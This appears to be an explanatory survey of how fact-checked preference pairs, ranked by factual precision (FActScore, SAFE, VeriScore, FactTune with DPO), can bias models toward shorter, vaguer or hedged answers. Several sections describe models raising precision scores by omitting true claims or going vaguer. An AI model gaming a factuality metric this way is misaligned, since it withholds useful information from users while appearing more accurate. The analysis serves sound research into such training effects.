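# Length and claim-count bias in preference pairs ranked by factual precision

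## How long answers are fact-checked and turned into preference pairs

Large language models often mix true statements with false ones, known as hallucinations. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to reduce hallucinations through training. They have a model write several answers to the same question, run an automatic fact-checker over each, and train the model to favour the answer with the larger share of statements that check out. A possible side effect is length and claim-count bias. An answer can raise its share of correct statements by saying less as well as by making fewer errors, so a model trained on these comparisons may learn to write shorter or less detailed answers. The size of this effect depends on how the answers are checked, scored and paired.

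### From one prompt to a set of pairs

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and simple version of the procedure, usually called FactTune. It first samples several answers from the model to a prompt such as "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma". The answers differ because the model draws each next word at random according to its own probabilities. For biographies, Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers per person.

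One biography in their paper describes Ma as a flutist, born in Paris in 1951 and known for classical standards and work across genres. It adds that Ma has played the Sydney Opera House, made bestselling albums with the violinist Lang Lang, and began a musical career at ten. Some of this is right, but Ma is a cellist born in 1955, and Lang Lang is a pianist.

A second language model then breaks the text into claims, which are short statements that can be checked separately, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris". Whole sentences are too coarse to check because many contain several pieces of information, only some of them supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The pipeline retrieves evidence for each claim from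 Wikipedia or a web search, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The whole pipeline, from extraction to judgement, is called a *verifier*.

Suppose the verifier extracts eight claims from the Ma biography and finds support for four: Paris, the classical repertoire, the work across genres and the Sydney Opera House. Write S for the number of supported claims, U for the unsupported ones and T for the total, so that T = S + U. Here S = 4, U = 4 and T = 8. Two quantities follow from these counts:

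- *Factual precision* is the supported share, S/T, here 0.5.
- The *detail level* is the number of supported claims, S, here 4.

Detail level differs from length. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model can lengthen an answer with false claims without changing S.

Suppose another of the ten samples gives the right birth year and instrument but repeats the errors about Lang Lang and the age of ten. It has S = 6 and T = 8, for a precision of 0.75. The procedure labels this answer *chosen* and the flutist biography *rejected*, and they form a preference pair with a precision margin of 0.25. Tian and colleagues compare every answer with every other, which gives 45 pairs from ten answers, or 13,320 biography pairs for the 296 people in the training set. They then drop the pairs with equal scores. Other recipes are more selective. Chen and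 colleagues, for example, also sample ten answers but keep at most one pair per prompt, chosen for its large precision margin.

No human judges these answers. Much of the appeal is the money this saves, since Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check a single biography.

### What the training step learns from

The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, whereas earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A frozen copy of the model from before DPO serves as the *reference model*.

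For one pair, the loss that training tries to make small is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)
$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would write answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the frozen reference. The first logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the chosen answer, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function σ turns the difference into the modelled probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. The constant β controls how far training can move the model from the reference. When β is large, a small shift in the probabilities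 is enough to make the loss small.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the cellist biography about 150 times more likely than before and the flutist biography about 150 times less likely, then with β = 0.1 the bracket comes to 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it also falls when both texts become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further.

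This formula doesn't include the precision scores, so it treats a pair at 0.75 against 0.50 the same as a pair at 0.51 against 0.50. The training signal contains two texts and a label for the winner, with nothing to mark "flutist" as the wrong word. The model may learn the right instrument from the Ma pair, but over thousands of pairs it can also learn any other feature that tends to separate winners from losers, such as a cautious tone, vaguer dates or fewer sentences. Chen and colleagues report that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they lack the false statements, and that DPO can exploit this difference in length.

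### Three verifiers

The label depends entirely on the verifier's counts, so the definition of a claim matters a great deal. Most work on long answers uses one of three verifiers: FActScore, built by Min and colleagues; SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, from Wei and colleagues (2024); and VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) presented as an improvement on the other two.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
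|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a claim | Any short statement with one piece of information | The same, rewritten to make sense alone | Only verifiable events and states |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Irrelevant claims | Count against the answer under human annotation; no separate label in the automatic version | A relevance check removes them | No relevance check |
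| Main score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, where nearly every sentence makes a checkable claim and Wikipedia covers most of them. The automatic version retrieves five passages for each claim, gives them to a language model with the claim, and asks "True or False?" Every claim has equal weight, so a birthplace counts as much as a Nobel Prize. The average excludes responses in which the model being evaluated declines to answer.

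In the original study, human annotators could label a claim irrelevant, for instance when it elaborated on an earlier claim that was itself wrong. These claims still counted in the denominator of the score. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and the remaining 14.2% were for refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of the first three. The automatic version has only the labels "supported" and "not supported", but it searches only the Wikipedia page of the person in question, so it will often mark a true statement about something else as unsupported.

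SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt with little change. It adds a step that rewrites each claim to stand on its own, because it searches the whole web and can't check a claim like "His notable film credits include The Game" without knowing who "he" is. It then asks a model whether each claim is relevant to the question and discards those that aren't. Song and colleagues ran this extraction on five texts. The relevance check discarded 11% of 211 claims, and they judged 58% of the discarded claims to be relevant. The test was small and run by the makers of a competing tool, but it suggests that filtering for relevance introduces errors.

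The VeriScore paper criticises both older tools for extracting everything, including opinions, metaphors and hypothetical examples that no source could confirm. The extracted claims can also overlap. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE produced separate claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's in 360 judgements and preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

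VeriScore does not filter out claims that are true but irrelevant. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) removed irrelevant claims, and precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every long-form method they tested.

"Unsupported" is also a weaker verdict than "false". Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of the claims that lower an answer's precision may be ones that the search results left unresolved. Min and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when checking claims against Wikipedia. Of 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, 3 had support elsewhere on the web.

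For the same reason, scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. The best automatic variants of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human score for each of three models. But the same GPT-4 biographies score 73.1 or 59.9 under the two standard configurations, and 50.1 under the open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025). The scores of ten models correlate almost perfectly across these set-ups, so relative comparisons are much more reliable than absolute ones.

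### The length penalty in FActScore

Min and colleagues knew that precision alone has a gap. They warned that a model which often refuses, or writes fewer facts, may score higher, and they recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts beside the score. The formula in their paper has no correction for short answers, but the software that Min (2023) released with it does. By default it multiplies the precision of any answer with fewer than ten claims by

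$$
\exp\left(1 - \frac{10}{T}\right)
$$

The penalty applies only to answers with fewer than ten claims. An answer with eight claims keeps 78% of its precision score, one with five keeps 37%, and one with two keeps less than 2%. The better Ma biography's score would drop from 0.75 to 0.58.

Ten claims are roughly two sentences, and according to the documentation, the penalty will usually not change the ranking of systems. That is plausible, since the twelve models in the original study averaged between 17 and 61 claims per biography. The penalty affects only answers of a line or two, so it has no effect when a model goes from forty claims to twenty. It also depends on T and not on S, so false claims count toward the threshold as much as true ones.

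The FActScore software returns the score with and without the penalty for short answers, and users can turn the penalty off with one setting. Later papers often use the plain fraction of claims that are supported. Tian and colleagues define an answer's truthfulness as this fraction, and Lage and Ostermann describe FActScore itself the same way. A FActScore in a later paper may therefore include no correction for brevity.

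### Recall and F1@K

The complement to precision is *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Computing it requires a list of those facts, which open questions don't have. Nobody can say, for example, how many facts belong in a biography of Yo-Yo Ma. A claim-by-claim check cannot detect omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and eventually became queen.

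The usual substitute replaces the missing list with a number. SAFE's authors fixed a target of K supported claims and defined recall as S/K, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall:

$$
F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)
$$

If an answer has no supported claims, its score is zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so both must be high for an answer to score well. Once the number of supported claims, S, reaches K, further supported claims do not increase recall.

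The score depends heavily on K. Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of claims that the compared models produced, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot prompts. At K = 26, the better Ma biography, with six supported claims out of eight, has a recall of 0.23 and an F1@K of 0.35. At K = 6, its F1@K is 0.86. *FactAlign* (2024) instead uses a fixed K of 100, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims. When K is a median, adding wordier models to the comparison can raise it and lower the other models' recall.

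Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers and can penalise a short reply to a question that needed no more. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while an older version averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0. They attribute the gap to recall. The choice of K can also change a score considerably. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results on LongFact, the set of prompts published with SAFE, in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku has the highest precision of the models in those results, at 92.8, but scores only 73.5 at K = 64.

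## Why ranking by the share of supported claims can favour saying less

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography. The model has a 0.95 probability of getting each of five central facts right, such as nationality and profession, and a 0.6 probability for each of fifteen minor facts, such as the dates of early jobs. It could write an answer with only the five central claims, or one with all twenty.

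The short answer has an expected 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 supported claims. The long answer adds another 15 × 0.6 = 9.

| | Five-claim answer | Twenty-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, S | 4.75 | 13.75 |
| Unsupported claims, U | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Precision, S/T | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| S − U | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| F1@20 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

A recipe that ranks by precision would label the short answer "chosen", although the long one contains nearly three times as many true claims. Precision gives no credit for the nine extra ones. Ranking by S − U or by F1@20 would give the opposite label. The better label depends on the reader. Someone who plans to print the biography unchecked may want the short answer, while someone looking for leads to follow up may want the long one.

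In the extreme case, an answer makes only one safe claim, and *FactAlign* warns that a model could get very high precision this way. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that an answer with one fact and an answer with fifty both have perfect precision if all their facts are correct, but fifty facts are much harder to write without an error.

The default length penalty in the FActScore software would reverse the result in this example by cutting the short answer's score to 0.35. However, the penalty mostly changes the length at which it is best to stop. An answer with the five central claims and five of the minor ones incurs no penalty and has an expected precision of 0.78, so it scores higher than both of the other answers.

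### When one more claim raises the score

The same reasoning works when we add a claim that is true with probability q to any answer with S supported claims out of T.

If S of an answer's T claims are supported, its precision is S/T. Adding a claim that has probability q of being supported changes the expected precision to (S + q)/(T + 1), which is higher than S/T exactly when q is higher than S/T. For example, if precision is 0.95, adding a claim with a 90% chance of being supported lowers the expected precision. If every claim in the answer is already supported, no further claim can raise its precision.

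For S − U, the number of supported claims minus the number of unsupported ones, a new claim adds 1 if it is supported, with probability q, and subtracts 1 otherwise. The expected change is 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 1/2, regardless of the other claims in the answer.

For F1@K, recall is S/K as long as S is below K, and the formula simplifies:

$$
F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{S}{T} \cdot \frac{S}{K}}{\frac{S}{T} + \frac{S}{K}} = \frac{2S}{T + K}
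$$

The new claim changes this to 2(S + q)/(T + 1 + K), which is higher when q exceeds S/(T + K), or half the current F1@K. Since F1@K can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 1/2, so below the cap F1@K can reward guessing. For the twenty-claim answer, the threshold is 0.34, so adding a claim with a 40% chance of being true would raise F1@20 while lowering both precision and S − U.

Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and F1@K becomes 2P/(P + 1), where P is precision. F1@K then ranks answers exactly as precision does, and another claim raises the score only if it is more reliable than the average of the others. The choice of K therefore decides which answer scores higher. In the example, the five-claim answer leads by 0.86 to 0.81 at K = 6, but the twenty-claim answer leads by 0.81 to 0.79 at K = 7.

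S − U can also favour brevity when the extra claims are more likely to be false than true. This happens easily with obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision on biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) describes ACPO, a method with a similar plus-one, minus-one score. Its preferred answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones for one model and slightly longer for another.

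### How much chance contributes

Short answers also win some comparisons for a reason unrelated to what the model knows. The share of supported claims varies more from sample to sample when an answer makes five claims than when it makes twenty, so short answers are more likely to score very high or very low by chance.

Suppose every claim has a 0.8 probability of being true, regardless of its position or the answer's length. All the claims are then true in 33% of five-claim answers but only about 1% of twenty-claim answers. Short answers also get low scores more often: 26% of five-claim answers have a precision of 0.6 or less, compared with 3% of twenty-claim answers.

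We now take ten samples, five of each length, and pair the one with the highest precision against the one with the lowest, breaking ties at random. The table compares this case with the earlier example, in which accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.6 after the central facts.

| | Every claim 0.8 | Central claims 0.95, minor claims 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sample is short | 85% | Over 99% |
| Lowest-scoring sample is short | 75% | 4% |
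| A short sample beats a long one | 48% | 94% |
| A long sample beats a short one | 42% | 3% |

When short and long answers are equally accurate, most pairs consist of two short answers, and DPO learns little about length from these pairs. A mild length bias remains if each claim is true with probability 0.8, because an answer's score can fall further below 0.8 than it can rise above it. The bias would disappear if the probability were 0.5.

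In the other column, nearly every pair has a short winner and a long loser. The last two rows, which apply to recipes such as FactTune that compare every sample with every other, show the same pattern. So chance alone explains why short answers are common among the best samples, but a strong tilt toward short winners occurs only if accuracy falls as answers get longer.

### Measurements of precision against length

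Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured this fall by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and changing only the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. Their verifier checks each claim against Wikipedia, then runs a Google search for the claims Wikipedia did not support. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 70% for FActScore.

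For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For the other subjects, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The additional 400 words were still mostly true, with a precision of about 89.5% if claims grow in proportion to words and the long biographies repeat what the short ones contain. By the rules above, adding them lowers precision but raises S − U and, below the cap, F1@K.

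A four-point difference in precision over a fivefold increase in length is also small. In an answer with forty claims, each 90% likely to be true, chance alone moves precision by about five points in either direction. Ten samples for one prompt, with no instruction about length, would probably differ in length by much less than a factor of five. For a model as accurate as GPT-4o on these subjects, the bias toward the shorter answer in any single pair is therefore likely to be weak, though a model trained on thousands of pairs could still learn it.

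#### Why accuracy falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all on biographies:

- **Error propagation**, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. They altered the facts in the first sentence, for instance by changing a date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the second it fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across everything after the first sentence it was slightly higher than before, at 91.2% against 90.8%.
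- **Long context**, in which the model gets worse simply because more text precedes each new word. They had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on the person's career after an "early life" section of varying length. Lengthening the first section from 100 to around 400 words changed the precision of the career section from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **Facts exhaustion**, in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to fall back on details it is less sure of. They compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Splitting the space raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

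They conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. The same mechanism operates in the constructed example, where the central facts come first and the minor ones later. They studied only one model and note that they could observe its answers but not its internal knowledge.

#### Where the errors sit

Older models show a much steeper decline. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) studied 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. For each biography, the researchers located the *drift point*, the place that best divides the claims into a mostly correct part and a mostly incorrect part. Even a randomly ordered list has a best split, so they also shuffled the claims for comparison. The separation was statistically significant in more than 40% of the biographies.

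They then calculated what would happen if the model stopped writing at the drift point. Precision rose from 44.6% to 81.7%, while the average answer shrank from 44 claims to 10. Stopping there removed 92% of the incorrect claims (U fell from about 24.3 to 1.8) but also 58% of the correct ones (S fell from about 19.6 to 8.2). S − U rose from about −5 to +6, because only about a third of the claims after the drift point were true. But F1@26, which uses the K that Song and colleagues chose for biographies, fell from 0.56 to 0.45.

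That stopping rule is an upper bound, since nobody knows the drift point before checking the facts. Spataru and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no fact-checking, which ends the text as soon as the end-of-text marker is among the ten most likely next tokens. It reached a precision of 70.3% with 5.4 claims per biography and kept only 19% of the correct claims. A model can gain 26 points of precision just by stopping sooner, and DPO on precision-ranked pairs could push a model of this kind in that direction.

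Min and colleagues had already found that precision was lower in the later parts of biographies from all three systems they studied. They suggested that the opening facts, such as nationality, appear more often in training data, and that early errors may also lead to later ones. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues favour the training-data explanation. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examined 4,989 claims in captions that the model LLaVA-1.5 wrote for pictures. Among claims that mention an object, the share with at least one object that was not in the picture rose from 6.7% for the first claim to 10.5% for the second, 13.6% for the third and 19.9% for the fourth and later ones. These captions are short and the errors are visual, so the figures may not apply to biographies.

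#### Evidence that the decline is not universal

Other results show no such decline. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in the share of false claims towards the end of answers. But its breakdown by position only covers answers of up to about a dozen claims, and a model may not run out of reliable facts that early. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compared several models and found a trade-off between precision and recall only in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote overly long answers.

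Training a model to write less does not necessarily make it more precise. In one ACPO experiment, the researchers trained Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, on pairs in which the chosen answer was the shortest sample and the rejected answer was a random one. The trained model made 10.6 claims per biography, down from more than 85, but its precision was 42.8%, about the same as the 42–43% before training. If it had dropped mainly its weakest claims, precision should have risen.

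Claim counts and precision can also move in opposite directions for an unrelated reason. In the same paper, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.5, which makes the choice of each word more random, increased Phi-3's claims per biography from 85 to 111 and lowered precision from 42.9% to 33.3%. The randomness probably caused many of the errors, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of length.

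Length can also distort comparisons between whole answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods. But a longer response has more chances to contain at least one error, even if each claim is just as reliable. In a small test, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 50 concise and 50 verbose answers written from retrieved documents. The documents supported a higher share of the content in the concise answers, but the verbose answers scored higher after a statistical correction for length.

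Even where accuracy falls with length, training on precision can leave the number of true claims intact or increase it. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used precision as the only reward in online reinforcement learning, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer. Their reward slightly favoured longer answers, because it was S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, and one with fifty true claims scores 0.98.

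### Word length and claim count

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of words rather than the number of claims, which the constructed example varied. Longer texts usually make more claims, but the number of claims per word changes with the writer and the subject. In the original FActScore study, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 154.5 words and 34.7 claims, while those from Perplexity AI, which uses a search engine, averaged 151.0 words and 40.8 claims.

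In newer models, the number of claims in a given length of text also varies between models and between sets of prompts. According to *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 both write biographies of about 88 words, but with 23.2 and 21.7 claims respectively. GPT-4o uses 3.9 words per claim in biographies and 5.0 on another set of prompts.

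The verifier also affects the ratio. A paragraph of advice or opinion makes a response longer but adds no claims under Song and colleagues' VeriScore, whereas FActScore would still split it into claims.

An answer's word count can change without changing the number of claims (T) or the number of supported claims (S), for example when a model tightens a wordy sentence. Two answers of equal length can also differ in T, so a filter that matches answers by word count does not fully match them by claim count.

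### Omission, vagueness and hedging

An answer can say less without becoming shorter. For example, the flutist biography of Yo-Yo Ma gives his birth year as 1951 instead of 1955. The model could change this statement in three ways.

| Change | New wording | S | U | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "born in 1951" | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Omission | No birth date | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Vagueness | "born in the 1950s" | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |
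| Hedging | "may have been born in 1951" | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 0.50 to 0.63 |

*Omission* drops the claim, which lowers T by one, so a claim count will reveal it. In the example this is harmless because the omitted claim was false, but a model that omits whatever it is unsure of will also lose true claims, as Llama 2 did at the drift point. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) tries to limit this loss by letting the user request a level of factuality. Its training examples remove only as much low-confidence content as each level requires. At the strictest level, 23.6% of the trained model's answers contained only verified facts, while the comparison methods produced no such answers.

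*Vagueness* means keeping a claim but making it less specific. The total number of claims (T) stays the same, but the number of supported claims (S) can rise and the number of unsupported claims (U) can fall, which improves S − U and F1@K as well as precision. Counting supported claims doesn't prevent this, because "born in the 1950s" counts as much as an exact date.

A vaguer claim can still be better than no claim. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model rate its confidence in each claim and write a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. The method then keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above a set threshold. Their example is the claim, from a 2023 demonstration of Google's Bard chatbot, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words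 "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative.

Goren and colleagues compare deleting doubtful claims with replacing them with vaguer ones. They needed a measure other than the number of claims, so they estimate how far each claim narrows down the set of people or things it could describe. Far fewer people were born in 1951 than in the 1950s, so the exact year carries more information. Across five models, replacing doubtful claims gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting them, by up to 36% on their combined measure.

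*Hedging* keeps a claim's content but weakens the commitment to it. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) defines hedges as words that express a low level of commitment to a claim. Its list includes "sometimes" and "approximately", so hedging and vagueness can overlap. For example, "approximately 4,000" is both less committed and less specific than "4,000". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) distinguishes omitting uncertain claims from expressing uncertainty about them, and proposes making the trade-off between specificity and factuality explicit.

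How a hedge affects the score depends on the verifier. It may remove the hedge and check "born in 1951", which leaves the score unchanged. It may skip the sentence as unverifiable, which affects the score in the same way as omitting it. Or it may count the claim that Ma *may* have been born in 1951 as supported.

In *Only Say What You Know*, GPT-5 revised answers by removing or softening any content that came from unreliable reasoning steps, without adding new information. Average precision over 1,000 answers rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. These averages do not show how much of the gain came from deleting claims and how much from softening them.

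## FactTune: pairs ranked only by factual precision

FactTune ranks its preference pairs only by factual precision, so it is an obvious place to look for a bias toward saying less. It trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, which are long out of date, but later papers still use the method as a baseline.

Tian and colleagues published two versions of the paper, with different data and results. The 2023 preprint covers 355 people and 200 medical conditions, and the ICLR 2024 version covers 463 people and 295 conditions. The figures below are from the ICLR version unless marked as from the preprint.

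### The data and the pairs

The biography set has 288 people for training, 50 for validation and 125 for testing. Llama-1 wrote ten one-paragraph biographies of each person. The medical set has 150 conditions for training, 45 for validation and 100 for testing. It has six questions about each condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?", except in the test set, which uses only one. Each question has six answers. Every person and condition has a Wikipedia page.

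This gives 12,960 biography pairs and 13,500 medical pairs, minus the ties. FactTune sets no minimum precision margin and does not control for length or claim count. The paper doesn't report the lengths or claim counts of the chosen and rejected answers, so it is unclear how often an answer was chosen because it was shorter or made fewer claims.

### Two ways to score an answer

*FactTune-FS* ranks answers by their FActScore precision. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a small Llama model trained for fact-checking judges them.

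*FactTune-MC* needs no reference text and relies on a language model's confidence instead. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and turns each into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
2. Llama-1 answers each question 20 times.
3. A simple text comparison groups the answers that match.
4. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the biography's score is the average over its claims.

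If Llama-1 gives Ma's birth year as 1955 in 14 of the 20 answers and as 1953 in the other 6, the claim scores 0.7. A variant, FactTune-EC (for "expected confidence"), squares each year's share of the answers and adds the results, which gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Both confidence scores depend on the question, not on the biography's answer to it. A biography with the year 1953 therefore gets the same credit as one with 1955, whereas FactTune-FS would rank the one with the correct year higher. The confidence scores mainly favour biographies that stick to topics on which Llama-1 answers consistently.

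### What happened to true and false claims

The table compares each trained model with the SFT model it started from. S, U and T are averages per answer. For medical questions, S includes only claims that GPT-3.5 also judged relevant to the question. The totals are sums of the published counts. The precision figures are the paper's own and differ slightly from S/T, probably because they are averages of each answer's precision.

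| Model and task | Training | S | U | T | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | SFT | 13.54 | 6.54 | 20.08 | 69.6% |
| | FactTune-FS | 14.51 | 3.74 | 18.25 | 81.2% |
| | FactTune-MC | 9.74 | 2.42 | 12.16 | 81.9% |
| Llama-2, biographies | SFT | 13.47 | 6.49 | 19.96 | 68.7% |
| | FactTune-FS | 19.32 | 2.76 | 22.08 | 88.0% |
| | FactTune-MC | 11.74 | 3.51 | 15.25 | 78.3% |
| Llama-1, medical | SFT | 9.96 | 6.86 | 16.82 | 60.0% |
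| | FactTune-FS | 12.60 | 4.18 | 16.78 | 74.6% |
| | FactTune-MC | 11.51 | 5.56 | 17.07 | 66.8% |
| Llama-2, medical | SFT | 10.68 | 6.22 | 16.90 | 62.7% |
| | FactTune-FS | 13.29 | 2.97 | 16.26 | 80.9% |
| | FactTune-MC | 12.94 | 5.26 | 18.20 | 70.6% |

FactTune-FS did not reduce the number of true claims in any of the four comparisons. On medical questions, the total number of claims barely changed, and true claims replaced false ones almost one for one. On Llama-2 biographies, the model made about two more claims than before, and the number of true claims rose by 43%.

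FactTune-MC cut Llama-1's biographies from about 20 claims to 12. It removed 63% of the false claims but also 28% of the true ones. The cut was selective, because random trimming to the same total would have left about 8.2 true claims and FactTune-MC kept 9.7. Llama-2 lost 13% of its true claims on biographies, but both models gained true claims on medical questions.

Precision alone can be misleading, as in the Llama-1 biographies, where FactTune-MC has slightly higher precision than FactTune-FS but a third fewer true claims. S − U is 10.8 for FactTune-FS, 7.3 for FactTune-MC and 7.0 for SFT. F1@26, calculated from the averages, is 0.66, 0.51 and 0.59 respectively, so by that measure FactTune-MC's biographies are worse than SFT's.

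#### Starting from a chat model

Tian and colleagues also trained Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. Before this training, it wrote fuller biographies, averaging 21.41 true and 6.30 false claims. FactTune-FS reduced these to 20.02 and 4.38, and FactTune-MC to 19.12 and 4.97. So FactTune-FS can reduce the number of true claims too, though here it cut them by only 6% while cutting false claims by 30%.

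Training this chat model on the medical pairs also helped a little with biographies. False claims fell to 5.45, while true claims fell only to 21.06. The medical pairs contain no facts about these people, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps which kinds of claims to avoid.

#### The headline figures

According to the ICLR abstract, FactTune's error rate is 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. The preprint's abstract gives 58% and 40%. The ICLR results support the 50% figure for medical questions, but on biographies the error rate falls from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The 53% appears to be the share of the error rate that remained.

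The FactTune-FS model trained from Llama-2 SFT makes 5.6 fewer claims per biography than Llama-2-Chat, with 3.5 fewer false claims and 2.1 fewer true ones. Some of the headline improvement therefore comes with a loss of detail, even though the model makes more true claims than the SFT model it started from.

The drop in errors is also larger in Tian and colleagues' preprint, where FactTune-FS removed 69% of the false claims in biographies, compared with 43% in the ICLR version. This is mostly because the SFT model made far fewer errors in the ICLR version. In the preprint, Llama-1 SFT made 13.78 true and 12.16 false claims per biography, FactTune-FS made 14.81 and 3.75, and FactTune-MC made 10.59 and 2.94. In both versions, FactTune-MC reduced the number of true claims per biography, while FactTune-FS did not.

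### What could explain the difference

One likely cause is how the confidence score works. If two biographies cover the same topics but only one has the right dates, FactTune-MC gives them the same score. Training on its pairs therefore does little to help a model choose the right date, but the model can raise its score by leaving out topics on which Llama-1 is inconsistent. FactTune-FS rewards both correcting a claim and dropping it.

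This does not explain why FactTune-MC gained true claims on medical questions, but the form of the questions may matter. The examples that Tian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 for rewriting medical claims include yes-or-no questions, such as whether the signs of breast cancer include a lump. With only two possible answers, the largest group always has at least half of the responses, so doubtful claims lower the score less. The gain may also not be stable, because in the preprint the number of true claims for Llama-2 fell slightly on the same task (11.75 to 11.41).

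*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) offers indirect evidence that confidence-based selection favours simpler content. The researchers removed doubtful claims from models' own answers, then trained the models on the rest with SFT. One filter checked claims against a document, while an internal filter used a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was supported. The internal filter removed more claims. In a sample of about 100 biography claims on which the filters disagreed, those that only the internal filter accepted tended to be less detailed. FactTune-MC instead estimates confidence from repeated answers and trains with DPO, so the result may not apply to it.

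The same paper includes a control that FactTune lacks. The researchers equalised the number of claims across filters and added a filter that kept claims at random. For Llama-2-Chat biographies, the results were:

| Training data | Claims per biography | Precision | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 31.6% | 0% |
| Random claims | 15.5 | 42.2% | 5.6% |
| Claims the document supports | 13.2 | 60.5% | 9.1% |
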